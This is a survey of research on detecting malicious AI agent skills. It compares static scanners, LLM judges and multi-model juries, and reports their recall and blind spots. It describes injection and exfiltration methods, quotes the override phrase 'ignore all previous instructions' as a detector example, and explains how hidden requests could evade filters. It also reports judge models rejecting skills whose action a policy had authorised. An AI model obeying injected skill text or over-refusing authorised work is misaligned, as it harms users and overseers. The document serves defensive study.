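VirusTotal reports that 62% of the skills it identified as malicious contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language. In Snyk's data, all 76 confirmed malicious skills triggered the detector for malicious code, and 91% also triggered the one for prompt injection. This apparent contradiction probably arises because the two companies distinguish code from text differently. Many of Snyk's examples are installation instructions that contain a command, which one scanner could treat as code and another as documentation.

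Liu and colleagues labelled 632 separate problems in their 157 skills, with 84.2% in SKILL.md and 8.5% in scripts. But only 33.1% of the 632 were attempts to manipulate the agent or hide instructions from the user. Most of the others were things like commands in the instruction file to download and run a program. Of the 157 skills, 118 (75%) ran code from an outside server.

In the confirmed cases, the skill's text is usually a way to deliver ordinary malware, which does the damage. Only 16 of the 157 cases clearly rely mainly on persuading the agent. The share may be higher in VirusTotal's newer and larger collection, but its 62% figure appears to include skills whose text tells the agent to download malware, so the share there remains unclear.

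Attacks that use only prose are the hardest to recognise by their effects. VirusTotal describes a skill for looking up public health statistics that made the agent report a false figure for malaria in one country. The skill stole nothing, downloaded nothing and contacted no suspicious server, so someone watching the agent would have seen a normal answer with a wrong number in it.

Few attackers hide their instructions from human readers. VirusTotal found that 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills (1.4%) had instructions where a person looking at the page would probably not see them, and it considers this count a minimum. Several of the 90 were harmless demonstrations. In most of the other malicious skills, a person who opened the files could read the malicious instruction, though it might be worded to look routine.

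Skills leave behaviour out of their descriptions much more often than they hide text. Liu and colleagues found undocumented behaviour in 73.2% of the confirmed skills, most often a connection to an undisclosed server, while only 9.5% disguised their code. They recommend comparing what a skill does with its description, which they consider more productive than searching for suspicious code. An audit limited to scripts would have covered only 8.5% of the problems they labelled. An antivirus check of the package would have passed the financial skill on ClawHub, because the malware was on another website.

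## Static review by rules and program analysis

In a static review, a scanner reads SKILL.md, the scripts and anything else in the folder without running them. It lists each finding with the rule that matched, the file and line, and a severity such as "low" or "critical". Most scanners then turn the findings into a score or a recommendation on whether to install the package.

The weather skill mentioned earlier can illustrate the main techniques. In its harmless version, SKILL.md has the agent run a short script when the user wants a forecast. The script reads the user's access key from an environment variable, a named setting that programs can look up. It then sends the weather service a request containing the key and the name of a city.

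### Five techniques on one harmless skill

Pattern rules search text for words or sequences of characters. Most are written as regular expressions, which allow for some variation in the text. On the weather skill, one rule matches the line that reads an environment variable and another matches the line that sends a request. The scanner reports these as two separate findings, without showing that both involve the same key. People write such rules from attacks they already know about, so a new kind of attack might match none of them. Liu and colleagues developed their 14 patterns from known malicious behaviour and a pilot study of 200 skills, and found 13 of the patterns in the skills they confirmed as malicious.

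Signatures identify specific known malware. A signature can be a hash (a short code computed from a file's exact contents) or a string or web address that the malware contains. Researchers often share signatures as rules in a format called YARA, which can combine several conditions. The weather skill matches no signature, but neither does a malicious skill that nobody has reported yet. VirusTotal flagged none of the 91 malicious test cases in *AgentTrap* (2026), a benchmark of third-party skills. Many shared rules are broader than a true signature. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a scanner that has 58,674 regular-expression and YARA rules and treats a match as supporting evidence for a later stage, not as a verdict.

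A syntax tree represents a script as a structure of statements, function calls and values. For the weather script, the tree contains one call that reads a setting and one that sends a request. If the script also had a comment warning against a dangerous function, a pattern rule could match the function's name in the comment, but the tree would contain no call to it. A scanner can build trees only for the programming languages it supports, and the prose in SKILL.md has no such structure.

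Data-flow analysis, also called taint tracking, follows sensitive data through a program. The scanner marks the access key when the script reads it, marks the request because it contains the key, and reports that the key reaches the network. This connects the read and the request, which pattern rules report separately. But a script that steals the key sends it along the same path as a legitimate script, and the two differ only in who controls the address. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports that three data-theft rules systematically raise false alarms when a skill reads its own key and calls its own service.

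A scanner can also compare the capabilities a package declares with those its code appears to use. The system in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) infers the minimum capability each code pattern requires, so it would infer from the request in the weather script that the skill needs at least network access. If the skill declared only that it reads files, the scanner would report a mismatch. However, the skill format does not require a full declaration. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that the header's list of pre-approved tools is optional, and that in at least one major agent every other tool remains available. A mismatch may therefore come from a harmless skill that declares nothing, and a malicious skill can avoid one by declaring everything it needs.

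### Why a warning matches the same rule as an attack

Suppose SKILL.md tells the agent to stop if a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions". A rule that searches for this phrase will flag the skill, because the warning contains the same words as the attack. The words that reverse the meaning may be in the same sentence, in the heading above it (as in Sanko and Tian's release-helper skill), or in the file's stated purpose. A rule could skip phrases that follow "never" or "do not", but it would also skip malicious text written to look like a warning.

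Static rules sometimes flag harmless text. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* that keyword rules mistook unrelated uses of "ignore" for prompt injection. An instruction to ignore blank rows in a spreadsheet could cause such an error. According to *SkillGate* (2026), two static scanners flagged security vocabulary in harmless documentation and often rated the matches severe enough to interrupt a developer's work.

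Security tools attract the most false positives, because they contain lists of the things they search for. ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* ran eight scanners without language models and selected the five skills that each scanner gave the highest total severity, which came to 35 different skills. An AI agent reviewed them and judged none to be malicious. Many were scanners or other defensive tools, including a prompt-injection detector with 118 findings. Adding up severities favours large packages, so the test does not measure accuracy on a typical skill, but it suggests that the skill with the most findings is not necessarily the most dangerous.

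### SkillsMetric: five scores and their blind spots

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these techniques and measures which attacks they catch. Its system gives each package five scores.

| Stage | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern density | Matches with over 50 rules for dangerous words and code, relative to the length of the text | 0.15 |
| Statistical anomaly | Unusual distributions of characters, which suggest encoded or encrypted content | 0.20 |
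| Data flow | Paths from a sensitive source, through a step such as encoding, to an outside destination | 0.30 |
| Import anomaly | Unusual combinations of software libraries, such as network access together with encoding | 0.15 |
| Capability mismatch | Differences between what SKILL.md declares and what the code does | 0.10 |

The total, from 0 to 100, is the weighted sum of the five scores plus a bonus of 5 points when two stages find something and 10 when three or more do. The statistical stage does not count towards the bonus because it overlaps with pattern density. Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand and gave data flow the largest weight because complete paths are rare in harmless code. The system flags any skill that scores 25 or more. In a collection of 138,133 public skills, 95% scored 16.77 or less.

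The test set contained 2,000 ordinary public skills and 266 malicious ones covering 16 types of attack. The researchers made 199 of the malicious skills by inserting an attack into a harmless skill. They acknowledge that a determined attacker would disguise attacks better, so the results may be optimistic.

The system's AUC, or area under the curve, was 0.93. This is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious skill scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures how well the system ranks skills, but a scanner also needs a threshold for flagging them. At a threshold of 25 points, recall was 62.4% and precision 63.4%, which works out to 166 malicious skills caught, 100 missed and about 96 false alarms.

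The researchers also used cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and testing on each in turn. This gave a precision of 89.4%, a recall of 62.2% and an F1 of 73.4%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. They don't explain why precision is so much higher than in the single run. Recall barely changed, so the system missed nearly four in ten malicious skills in both tests.

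The detection rate depended heavily on the type of attack. The table leaves out four types with only two to six test skills each.

| Type of attack | Test skills | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration (sending data out) | 28 | 93% |
| Code hidden inside other content | 28 | 93% |
| Code encrypted with RSA | 28 | 89% |
| Dangerous command in plain text | 29 | 83% |
| Code scrambled with XOR, a simple cipher | 19 | 68% |
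| Lasting backdoor on the computer | 11 | 64% |
| Encoded payload | 29 | 45% |
| Running a binary program | 19 | 42% |
| Prompt injection in natural language | 12 | 42% |
| Running a script from another site | 29 | 28% |
| Changing the computer's settings | 9 | 22% |
| Destroying the user's files | 11 | 0% |

The weights explain much of this. A complete path from a saved password to the network earns the full data-flow score of 30 points, which is enough by itself. A malicious instruction in ordinary prose contains no data path, imported libraries or unusual distribution of characters, so it can score only for suspicious words, which are worth at most 15 points. The prompt injections the system caught also contained blocks of code.

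The attacks that destroyed files used standard functions for deleting files or changing permissions, with no network traffic, unusual imports or encoded content. Deletion commands are so common in harmless skills that flagging them all would produce a very large number of false alarms. SkillsMetric does not check which folder a command names, so it cannot distinguish deleting a temporary folder from deleting the user's projects.

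The paper does not explain the 28% for scripts from other sites. A likely reason is that the harmful code isn't in the package. The package needs only one line to fetch and run it, and one line adds little to the density score of a long file. This may be the most serious gap in practice, since most of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious ran code from an outside server.

Some of these rates are imprecise because the samples are small. Detecting 0 of 11 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 28%, and detecting 5 of 12 is compatible with a rate from 15% to 72%. The explanations from the method are better evidence of a blind spot than the percentages.

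Chen and colleagues also scored the SKILL.md files, but not the scripts, of all 138,133 public skills and flagged 2,414 (1.75%). The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners.

### MalSkills: connecting evidence across files

Some attacks are not visible in any single file. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for troubleshooting remote connections. SKILL.md instructs the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A configuration file adds the user's saved cloud credentials to the bundle and names a server, and a script sends the bundle there. Any one of these files could belong to a real support tool. The paper's system, MalSkills, reconstructs the connection between the files in three stages.

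The system first lists the sensitive operations in every file, such as running commands, reading files, contacting a server or installing software. For code and configuration files, it uses 2,665 rules that cover ten programming languages. For prose, a language model picks out instructions that imply an operation, such as a request to send debugging information somewhere. The model has to report evidence with line numbers and must not give a verdict. When the same pattern keeps appearing, the system drafts a new rule, tests it on other skills and adds it to the collection.

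MalSkills then works out what each operation acts on and builds a dependency graph that links files, operations, the objects they act on and the data that passes between them. In the troubleshooting skill, the graph contains a path from the credentials file through the bundle to the outside server. Program analysis can trace such paths in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. Where it can't trace a link, a language model infers it, for example by recognising that "token" in a script and "API key" in the instructions mean the same thing.

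The system then compares the graph with known patterns of malicious behaviour. A pattern matches only if the operations are connected, so a skill that reads a password and separately downloads a map does not match a pattern for password theft. A language model reads a summary of the relevant part of the graph and makes the final judgement.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 100 malicious skills from reported attacks on ClawHub and 100 popular harmless ones, removing one component at a time.

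| Version | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92% | 5% |
| No rules for extracting operations | 27% | 0% |
| No model for extracting operations | 91% | 5% |
| No pattern matching on the graph | 92% | 5% |
| No model for the final judgement | 82% | 49% |

The rules found nearly all the operations that mattered, but without the model's judgement the system flagged almost half of the harmless skills. Connecting the evidence was evidently not enough to tell whether the behaviour was legitimate. The test probably overstates how well the rules work, because the malicious skills came from known attacks with fairly explicit commands.

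The researchers then scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries. MalSkills flagged 620, and human reviewers confirmed that 400 of them (65%) were malicious. These make up 0.27% of the collection, which fits the earlier estimate of a few malicious skills per thousand. The reviewers classed 359 of the 400 as data theft. The registries had not yet confirmed the findings when the paper appeared.

On ClawHub, the reviewers confirmed 230 of 252 flagged skills (91%), compared with 170 of 368 (46%) on the other six registries. Malicious skills may be more common on ClawHub, but the system may also be best at recognising attacks like those in its benchmark, which came from ClawHub. Many false alarms were skills that installed software from the internet or used a key with a remote service. Judging them often required looking at what a link would download, which is outside the package.

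Nobody knows how many malicious skills the scan missed. In the smaller test, the missed skills were mainly those whose documentation persuaded the user to do something, such as download a program from another site. The fake financial skill that VirusTotal found on ClawHub worked this way.

### The static engines of two widely used scanners

Cisco's skill-scanner runs its rule-based checks first and gives the results to a language model only if the user turns that stage on. According to Cisco's *Architecture*, three engines run by default. The first applies regular expressions, YARA rules and small Python programs that check the whole package. The second, a bytecode engine, checks that compiled Python files match their source code, since a reviewer reads the source but the computer may run the compiled version. The third, a pipeline engine, follows data through chains of shell commands that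 each pass their output to the next.

Cisco's optional *Behavioral Analyzer* builds syntax trees and tracks data flow. Despite its name, it never runs the code. In an example from Cisco's documentation, one file in a skill collects credentials, another encodes them and a third sends them out, and the analyzer connects all three. It tracks data most precisely in Python and uses simpler rules for shell scripts.

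The scanner also reports an analyzability score, which Cisco's *Features* describes as the share of a package's content, weighted by file size, that the engines were able to analyse. A score below 70% counts as high risk by default. This is a sensible precaution, because a package full of unreadable files would otherwise produce few findings and look clean.

Cisco uses adjustable policies to reduce false alarms. The default policy in its *Scan Policy Guide* skips 14 rules in documentation folders, while the strict policy skips 7. The default also assigns a low severity to commands that download and run an installer from any of 17 well-known sites, while the strict policy makes no such exceptions. Skipping rules in documentation is risky because an agent may follow the instructions there. In the Paperclip campaign, the malicious text was in an installation guide.

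The same policy partly addresses the kind of file deletion that SkillsMetric missed. It lists folders that are normally safe to delete, such as those for temporary build files, and the scanner flags deletion anywhere else. SkillsMetric's 0% for file destruction therefore reflects its design rather than a limit of static review. Cisco's scanner will still raise false alarms when a skill has a good reason to delete a folder that isn't on the list.

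NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks for similar problems, and the company runs it on skills before adding them to its catalogue. According to NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, it checks for 68 patterns in 17 categories. An earlier description, NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, lists 64 patterns, including regular expressions for prompt injection, syntax-tree rules for calls that run other code, five data-flow rules, and checks for permissions that a package uses without declaring. The scanner also looks up the package's software dependencies in a public database of known vulnerabilities.

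SkillSpector adds 50 points for a critical finding, 25 for high, 10 for medium and 5 for low, and multiplies the total by 1.3 if the package contains executable scripts. Above 50 points, it advises against installing the skill. One of its data-flow rules treats any path from a credential to the network as critical. If that rule matched the harmless weather skill, the finding would score 65 points, enough for static analysis alone to reject the skill. Eleven low-severity findings are also enough for a rejection, even without a script.

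The two scanners also differ in how their language models can change static findings. In the configuration that Yang and colleagues tested, Cisco's model could add findings or raise their severity but could not remove any, while NVIDIA's could discard static findings it classified as harmless. NVIDIA's scanner is therefore more likely to remove a rule's false alarms, but also more likely to discard correct findings.

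### What static review does well

Static review is fast enough for a registry to rescan every package whenever its maintainers add a rule. SkillsMetric processed 142 skills a second, so it could score its whole collection of 138,133 in about 16 minutes. Chen and colleagues estimate that a language model reviews about one skill a second.

The same files and rules also produce the same findings each time, except when a check relies on an outside database that has changed. Each finding points to a line that the skill's author can check or dispute. Instructions in a package can't stop a rule from reporting the text it matches, but they might influence a language model.

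Static review is most useful against known malware, because attackers reuse their work. The busiest publisher in Liu and colleagues' study repeated the same lines in every skill, so a rule for one of those lines would find every copy. Rules also catch things a human reader easily overlooks, such as invisible characters or a compiled file that differs from its source. But these strengths depend on recognisable text or code, so detection falls when attackers disguise a package. Cisco warns that a clean result from its *Skill Scanner* does not mean there is no risk.

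Chen and colleagues propose using static review as a filter, so that a language model examines only the roughly 2% of skills that the rules cannot confidently classify. They estimate that this would cost about a fiftieth as much as having the model read every skill. However, the model would never see a malicious skill that the filter had passed. Wang and colleagues blame this weakness for the poor result of Liu and colleagues' pipeline, which was built for a survey and missed 91 of the 100 malicious skills in their test. For attacks written in plain prose, which SkillsMetric scores low, the filter would save money mainly by skipping the files that it is most important for the model to read.

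## Language models as reviewers

A language model can assess prose that static rules assess poorly. It can distinguish a warning about an attack from the attack itself and detect that a weather skill has no reason to open a password file. An LLM judge uses this ability to evaluate a whole package. Its accuracy depends on the model, the files it receives and the question in its prompt.

### From files to a verdict

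*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers SKILL.md, the scripts, the configuration files and any tool definitions, and labels each part by type. A judge then reads these parts but doesn't run them, so it has to infer what a script would do.

The prompt first describes the task and defines each possible verdict. It then gives the scoring rules and a list of seven threats, such as prompt injection, data theft and tampering with the agent's long-term memory, followed by the skill's files and the required answer format. For each problem, the judge must identify the text concerned, explain the danger, describe a possible attack and suggest a fix. It then classifies the skill as benign, suspicious or malicious and gives its confidence from 0 to 1. The confidence is the model's own estimate, and Hossain and colleagues have not checked whether verdicts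 with a confidence of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten.

If a skill is too long for the context window, the system cuts part of it and records the cut. The paper contradicts itself on the order of cuts, saying both that code is cut last and that instructions have priority. It treats instructions as the main threat, so the system probably keeps those and cuts code. A harmful script in the cut part would then not be reviewed.

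*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) describes separate scanners for different categories of threat, which combine several customised language-model judges with fixed rules. Each category has a set severity, so the judges determine only whether a problem is present. ClawScan, the scanner behind ClawHub's verdicts, runs two static scanners and then GPT-5.5 with a fixed prompt and answer format, according to its documentation.

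A judge's score may also measure a skill's risk rather than its malice. Hossain and colleagues have their judge rate five properties from 0 to 3: how easily a user's text can redirect the skill (R), how sensitive its data is (D), how hard its actions are to undo (U), how far harm could spread (S) and how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills (C). The score, out of 10, is (2R + 1.5D + 1.5U + 2S + 2C) / 2.7. In their example, a skill that deletes emails at the user's request gets ratings of 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2 and a score of 7.2, or "high", although it does exactly what the user wants.

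Hossain and colleagues report that, on 100 labelled skills, the judge caught all 78 malicious ones and wrongly flagged none of the 22 benign ones. But they also list a precision of 96%, which would mean about three false alarms. Even a perfect result on so few skills is compatible with missing up to 5% of malicious skills and wrongly flagging up to 15% of benign ones.

### A yes-or-no test

Schmotz and colleagues tested a much simpler judge on skills from SKILL-INJECT. They gave the model SKILL.md and any scripts, but no threat list, and asked whether it would recommend the skill. The model had to answer yes or no, even if it was unsure, and then give its reasons.

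Seven models judged clean skills, skills with an injection, and injected skills accompanied by a policy that authorised the injected action. The table shows how often each model recommended the skill. A good judge would recommend skills often in the first and last columns and rarely in the middle one.

| Model | Clean | Injected | Injected, action authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
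| GPT-5.2-Codex | 95.6% | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.2% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 10.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 97.1% | 16.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.1% | 17.6% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 98.5% | 35.3% | 67.6% |

The judges recommended 88% to 99% of the clean skills and rejected most of the injected ones. Each condition probably had 68 cases, because the percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 68. The benchmark has only 23 skills, so the clean cases probably include the same skills several times.

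The last column shows a different weakness. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 rejected every skill whose action the policy allowed, and GPT-5.2-Codex rejected nearly all of them. Explicit authorisation made these three models less likely to recommend a skill. In one case, Opus 4.5 objected that a skill for Word documents uploaded files to an unfamiliar server, and described the policy approving that server as an attempted prompt injection.

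The policy's all-caps heading and closing demand for compliance may have contributed. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's recommendation rate rose from 10.3% to 63.2% with policies in the same format. It rejected as many injected skills as Sonnet 4.5 and was far better at taking the policy into account, though it also rejected more clean skills than any other model. A judge that catches many attacks may therefore be strict without taking the context into account.

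The middle column is also flawed because it counts every rejection as correct, even when the harm depends on a policy that the judge has not seen. If a registry rejects the presentation skill with the backup instruction, the company that owns the server can't use it, but approving the skill could lead other companies to send their files to a stranger. No model, however capable, can give a single public verdict that is right for both the owner and the other companies.

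A judge could instead report that the skill uploads every presentation to a particular address and that only people who trust that address should install it. The yes-or-no format ruled out this kind of answer, but ClawHub's reports allow it. For example, *PwnClaw Security Scan* (2026) passes a security-testing skill but advises users to confirm that they have permission to test the target.

### Choosing which passages to read

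Most skills are long and mostly harmless, so a model that judges a whole skill processes a lot of ordinary text. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a method called Locate-and-Judge, in which a very small model picks out a few passages and a stronger model judges only those.

The selection relies on attention. When a language model processes a token, it assigns each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token influences the result. Etteib and colleagues assume that an injected instruction must receive a lot of attention to work. Ordinary instructions receive attention too, so a high score puts a passage on a short list but does not show that the passage is malicious.

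The method works as follows:

1. A program splits the skill into natural units, such as headings, paragraphs, list items and blocks of code.
2. A model with half a billion parameters reads the skill, with a prompt telling it to understand the instructions that determine how an agent should behave. The prompt tells it not to judge whether they are malicious.
3. For each token, the system averages the attention it receives from the final part of the prompt, across the model's last four layers. A passage's score is the sum of its tokens' averages.
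4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads each of the five highest-scoring passages with a little surrounding text and estimates the probability that it contains a malicious instruction.
5. The system flags the skill if the highest of the five estimates exceeds a threshold.

The laboratory test used 141 skills from SKILL-INJECT, 21 of them malicious. The injected passage was among the top five passages in 86% of the malicious skills and among the top ten in 95%. Counting suspicious keywords also reached 86% with five passages but did no better with ten, because it can't rank a passage that contains none of the keywords.

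When the judge read five passages, it caught 11 of the 21 malicious skills (52%) and raised no false alarms. It caught 12 when it read ten passages and 10 when it read all of them. The low recall is partly due to a threshold the researchers had set to avoid any false alarms in earlier calibration. Since the selection left out the injection in only three skills, the judge must have read the injection and still cleared the skill in at least seven of the ten it missed.

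### The scan of 134,934 skills

Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh. For comparison, they had the same judge read every skill in full. Two reviewers examined 359 skills that at least one method had flagged.

| Reviewers' conclusion | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious and openly so | 49 |
| Malicious but disguised as a useful skill | 82 |
| Tool for attacking other systems, such as security testing | 80 |
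| False alarm | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

Of the 82 hidden malicious skills, 35 stole passwords or other secrets and 34 installed malware. One was described as a tool for preparing software projects for release, but it collected all files likely to contain a key or password and uploaded them to a location described as the team's shared storage. A stock-analysis skill sent all its requests through a server its author had specified in a single line, so whoever controlled the server could read and change the traffic.

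Locate-and-Judge flagged 68 of the hidden malicious skills, while full reading flagged only 37. Full reading did slightly better on the openly malicious skills, flagging 44 to Locate-and-Judge's 41. Etteib and colleagues suggest that pages of harmless documentation dilute the evidence when the judge reads everything, which fits the results. However, these rates include only malicious skills that at least one of the two methods found, so the number that both missed is unknown.

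In the scan, more misses came from how the program split the text than from the judge, although the judge had appeared to be the main source in the laboratory test. Of the 22 malicious skills that only full reading caught, 13 contained a one-line installation command that the program had not separated from the surrounding text. A second reading of the complete text would catch such cases, at extra cost.

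The reported precision of 83% counts only the 131 malicious skills and the 27 false alarms. If the 80 attack tools count as false alarms, precision falls to 55%. Malicious skills made up 36% of everything the reviewers examined. Two people with training in the field read the full text of the 121 disputed skills and still could not settle whether they were malicious.

In a comparison of scanners on 78 of the reviewed skills, Locate-and-Judge had an F1 of 92.5%. However, 65 of those skills were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have had an F1 of about 91%. The comparison also put other scanners at a disadvantage because the sample came from skills that Locate-and-Judge or full reading had already flagged.

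The judge's input for the whole scan cost an estimated $34, compared with about $76 for full reading. That is a little more than a twofold saving, not the order-of-magnitude saving claimed in the paper's abstract. Because the judge costs so little, better detection of hidden attacks is a stronger reason to use the method than the roughly $42 it saved.

### Giving a small model the evidence

Some organisations do not want to send private skills to an outside company's model, and their own computers may be able to run only small ones. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that small models reading a package unaided rarely raised false alarms but missed many malicious skills. Their system, SkillLite, divides the review so that the model doesn't have to find, connect and interpret the evidence all at once.

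Static analysers first list sensitive operations in the package, such as reading passwords, contacting servers or skipping approval. The small model then reads SKILL.md and writes down the skill's purpose and the capabilities it should need. The system attaches the relevant source text to each finding, and the model judges whether the purpose requires each operation, whether the files contain a credible innocent explanation, and whether several harmless-looking operations are dangerous together.

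Ou and colleagues tested the system with Gemma 4 E4B on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Malicious / benign skills | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Seconds per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 3,944 / 4,000 | 86.9% | 5.1% | 90.5% | 27.4 |
| SkillTrustBench | 2,863 / 1,643 | 96.1% | 5.0% | 96.6% | 28.5 |
| Malicious skills confirmed in public registries | 157 / 299 | 73.7% | 4.8% | 80.7% | 19.4 |

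SkillLite improved F1 for all five small models tested on all three benchmarks, by 9.2 to 73.6 percentage points. The 96.6% figure is probably too favourable, because the researchers left out 1,014 skills that SkillTrustBench labels only as suspicious. The best guide to real attacks is the third benchmark, which contains the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. SkillLite missed about a quarter of them.

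On SkillTrustBench, the model's recall fell from 96.1% to 32.6% when the system ran without the static findings, and to 29.2% without the description of the skill's purpose. A small model evidently needs that description to classify an operation as malicious, so its verdict depends heavily on information supplied by the skill's author.

### A jury of three models

Hou and Yang (2026), in *SkillSieve*, use several models from different companies. Static rules first clear about 86% of skills. For the rest, one model answers four separate questions:

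- Do the instructions match the stated purpose?
- Does the skill need the permissions it requests?
- Does it conceal anything or avoid safety checks?
- Do the scripts match SKILL.md?

Skills with a high combined score go to three other models, which vote independently. If they disagree, each reads the others' evidence and votes again. A skill passes only if all three consider it safe. If only two do, the system treats it as malicious until a person has reviewed it.

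The test used 390 labelled skills from ClawHub, 55 of them malicious.

| Stage | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static rules | 34.2% | 100% | 106 |
| With the four questions | 66.3% | 100% | 28 |
| With the jury | 91.2% | 94.5% | 5 |

The static stage's perfect recall is little evidence of how it would perform on new skills, because Hou and Yang chose its threshold on the same 390 skills. The jury removed 23 false alarms but also passed three malicious skills. A skill passes only if all three models accept it, so all three must have missed each of these. Models from different companies can make the same mistake, so their votes are not fully independent evidence.

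The jury was immediately unanimous on 76 of the 83 skills it received, and four went to a human reviewer. One of those four was malicious, and a simple majority vote would have passed it, so disagreement within the jury was a useful signal for human review.

### Text addressed to the judge

A judge has to read the attacker's text, which may include statements meant to influence the verdict. Unlike an agent, a judge that only returns a verdict has no tools that the attacker could use to steal or delete anything. But if it wrongly approves a malicious skill, thousands of people could still install it.

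The simplest defence is to treat instructions to the reviewer as evidence against the skill, since an honest author has little reason to include them. However, a judge may then raise the same false alarms about security tools as static rules do. In an April verdict on a security scanner for agents (ClawHub, 2026), the judge considered the skill broadly consistent with its purpose, but rated it suspicious partly because SKILL.md contained signs of prompt injection. Opus 4.5 made a similar error when it treated a genuine policy as an attack.

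An operator can also limit what the judge can change. In the Cisco configuration mentioned earlier, a manipulated judge could not erase the rules' findings, but this does not protect against an attack in plain prose that the rules never flagged. A jury adds another obstacle, because one manipulated model cannot approve a skill by itself.

It remains unclear how well these defences work against text aimed at the judge. Hou and Yang's system detected all 100 disguised skills in a separate test, but none of the five techniques in that test, such as encoding and delayed triggers, involved addressing the judge.

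### The skill's own explanation

A judge usually learns a skill's purpose from the skill itself, so an attacker can declare a purpose that makes the harmful operation look necessary. For example, reading and uploading passwords seems to fit a skill that claims to back them up. Ou and colleagues report that most of SkillLite's errors on the real malicious skills were misses in which sensitive operations could appear consistent with the declared function.

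The results for hidden skills in Etteib and colleagues' scan may have a similar cause. The judge that read the whole skill, including all of its cover story, missed more than half of the disguised attacks. The researchers' explanation is that the harmful passage was hard to notice among so much other text, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

One reply is to ask for more than a plausible purpose. For the most serious attempts to control the agent, SkillLite requires the model to find specific evidence that the behaviour is harmless, not just a general explanation. Hou and Yang's question about permissions is also useful, because a skill with a believable purpose may still request more access than it needs.

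These questions make a false explanation harder to write, but a judge still needs information from outside the package, such as a list of the company's approved addresses, to tell who controls a server. Without it, a judge reviewing the password skill should report that the upload fits the stated purpose but that nobody has confirmed the destination.

### Cheaper models and shorter inputs

Registries receive many skills and users expect quick answers, so operators have reasons to choose a small model and cut long files, but both choices can weaken the review. Hossain and colleagues tried four models as judges on their labelled set, and the share of skills flagged ranged from 35% for Mixtral-8x7B to 95% for Qwen2.5-32B. They do not say whether the shares refer to all 100 skills or only to the 78 malicious ones. A perfect judge would have flagged 78% in the first case and 100% in the second,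 so 95% isn't clearly the best result, but 35% is far too low in either case. These are old models, and the result mainly shows that users learn little from a judge's design unless they also know which model it runs on.

GPT-5 mini, a small model, produced ClawHub's verdict on the security scanner. Some code had been left out of the review or cut short, and the verdict included advice that users inspect that code themselves. Cost can also mean that no language model reviews a skill. According to Cisco's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its scanner's basic checks work without an API key (the code that gives access to an outside company's model), but the optional review by a language model needs one.

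Operators can save money without weakening the judge. Hou and Yang send only suspicious skills to language models and estimate an average cost of $0.006 per skill, or $297 for the 49,592 skills in their ClawHub archive. Sending every skill to a single model would cost about $496. The saving again depends on the static stage not clearing any malicious skills as safe. For a registry that reviews each version once for all its users, a few hundred dollars seems a small price to avoid that risk.

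A weak judge is therefore hard to justify at a large registry, but easier to justify for someone who has to run the model privately. SkillLite is a reasonable choice for private use, although a wait of 20 to 30 seconds makes it better suited to checks before installation than to checks each time an agent opens a skill. Any judge should list the files it did not read and should not call a partly reviewed package safe.

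### What theory says about filters

Better models and longer inputs should improve these results, but there may be a limit to what any filter can do. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can block harmful prompts and still let innocent ones through. A skill judge also filters text before it reaches a model, so the theorem appears to apply to it.

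The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a mathematical problem that is quick to create but slow to solve. In the standard example, someone multiplies two large prime numbers to get n, chooses a number r, and asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Anyone who knows the two primes can use a shortcut, but everyone else has to start with r and square t times in sequence, which more computers can't speed up.

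An attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to a puzzle and hides the result in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, recover the request and carry it out, but a much faster filter does not, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The theorem depends on several assumptions, some of which fit skill review better than others.

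| Assumption | Does it fit skill review? |
|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzles exist | Cryptographers generally expect so, but nobody has proved it |
| Innocent prompts vary widely | Yes, since skills differ greatly in subject and wording |
| The filter can query the model but can't inspect its internal workings | Usually, since registries rarely have access to the inside of commercial models |
| The filter has much less computing time than the model | Often not, because a reviewer can use a strong model and take longer than the agent |
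| The model decodes and obeys the hidden request | No evidence that ordinary agents do this unprompted |

The last assumption fits skill auditing least well. Ball and colleagues construct a special model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that the result still matters because weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have later led to real attacks. An ordinary agent would probably need instructions for decoding the request, and a judge could see those instructions in the skill.

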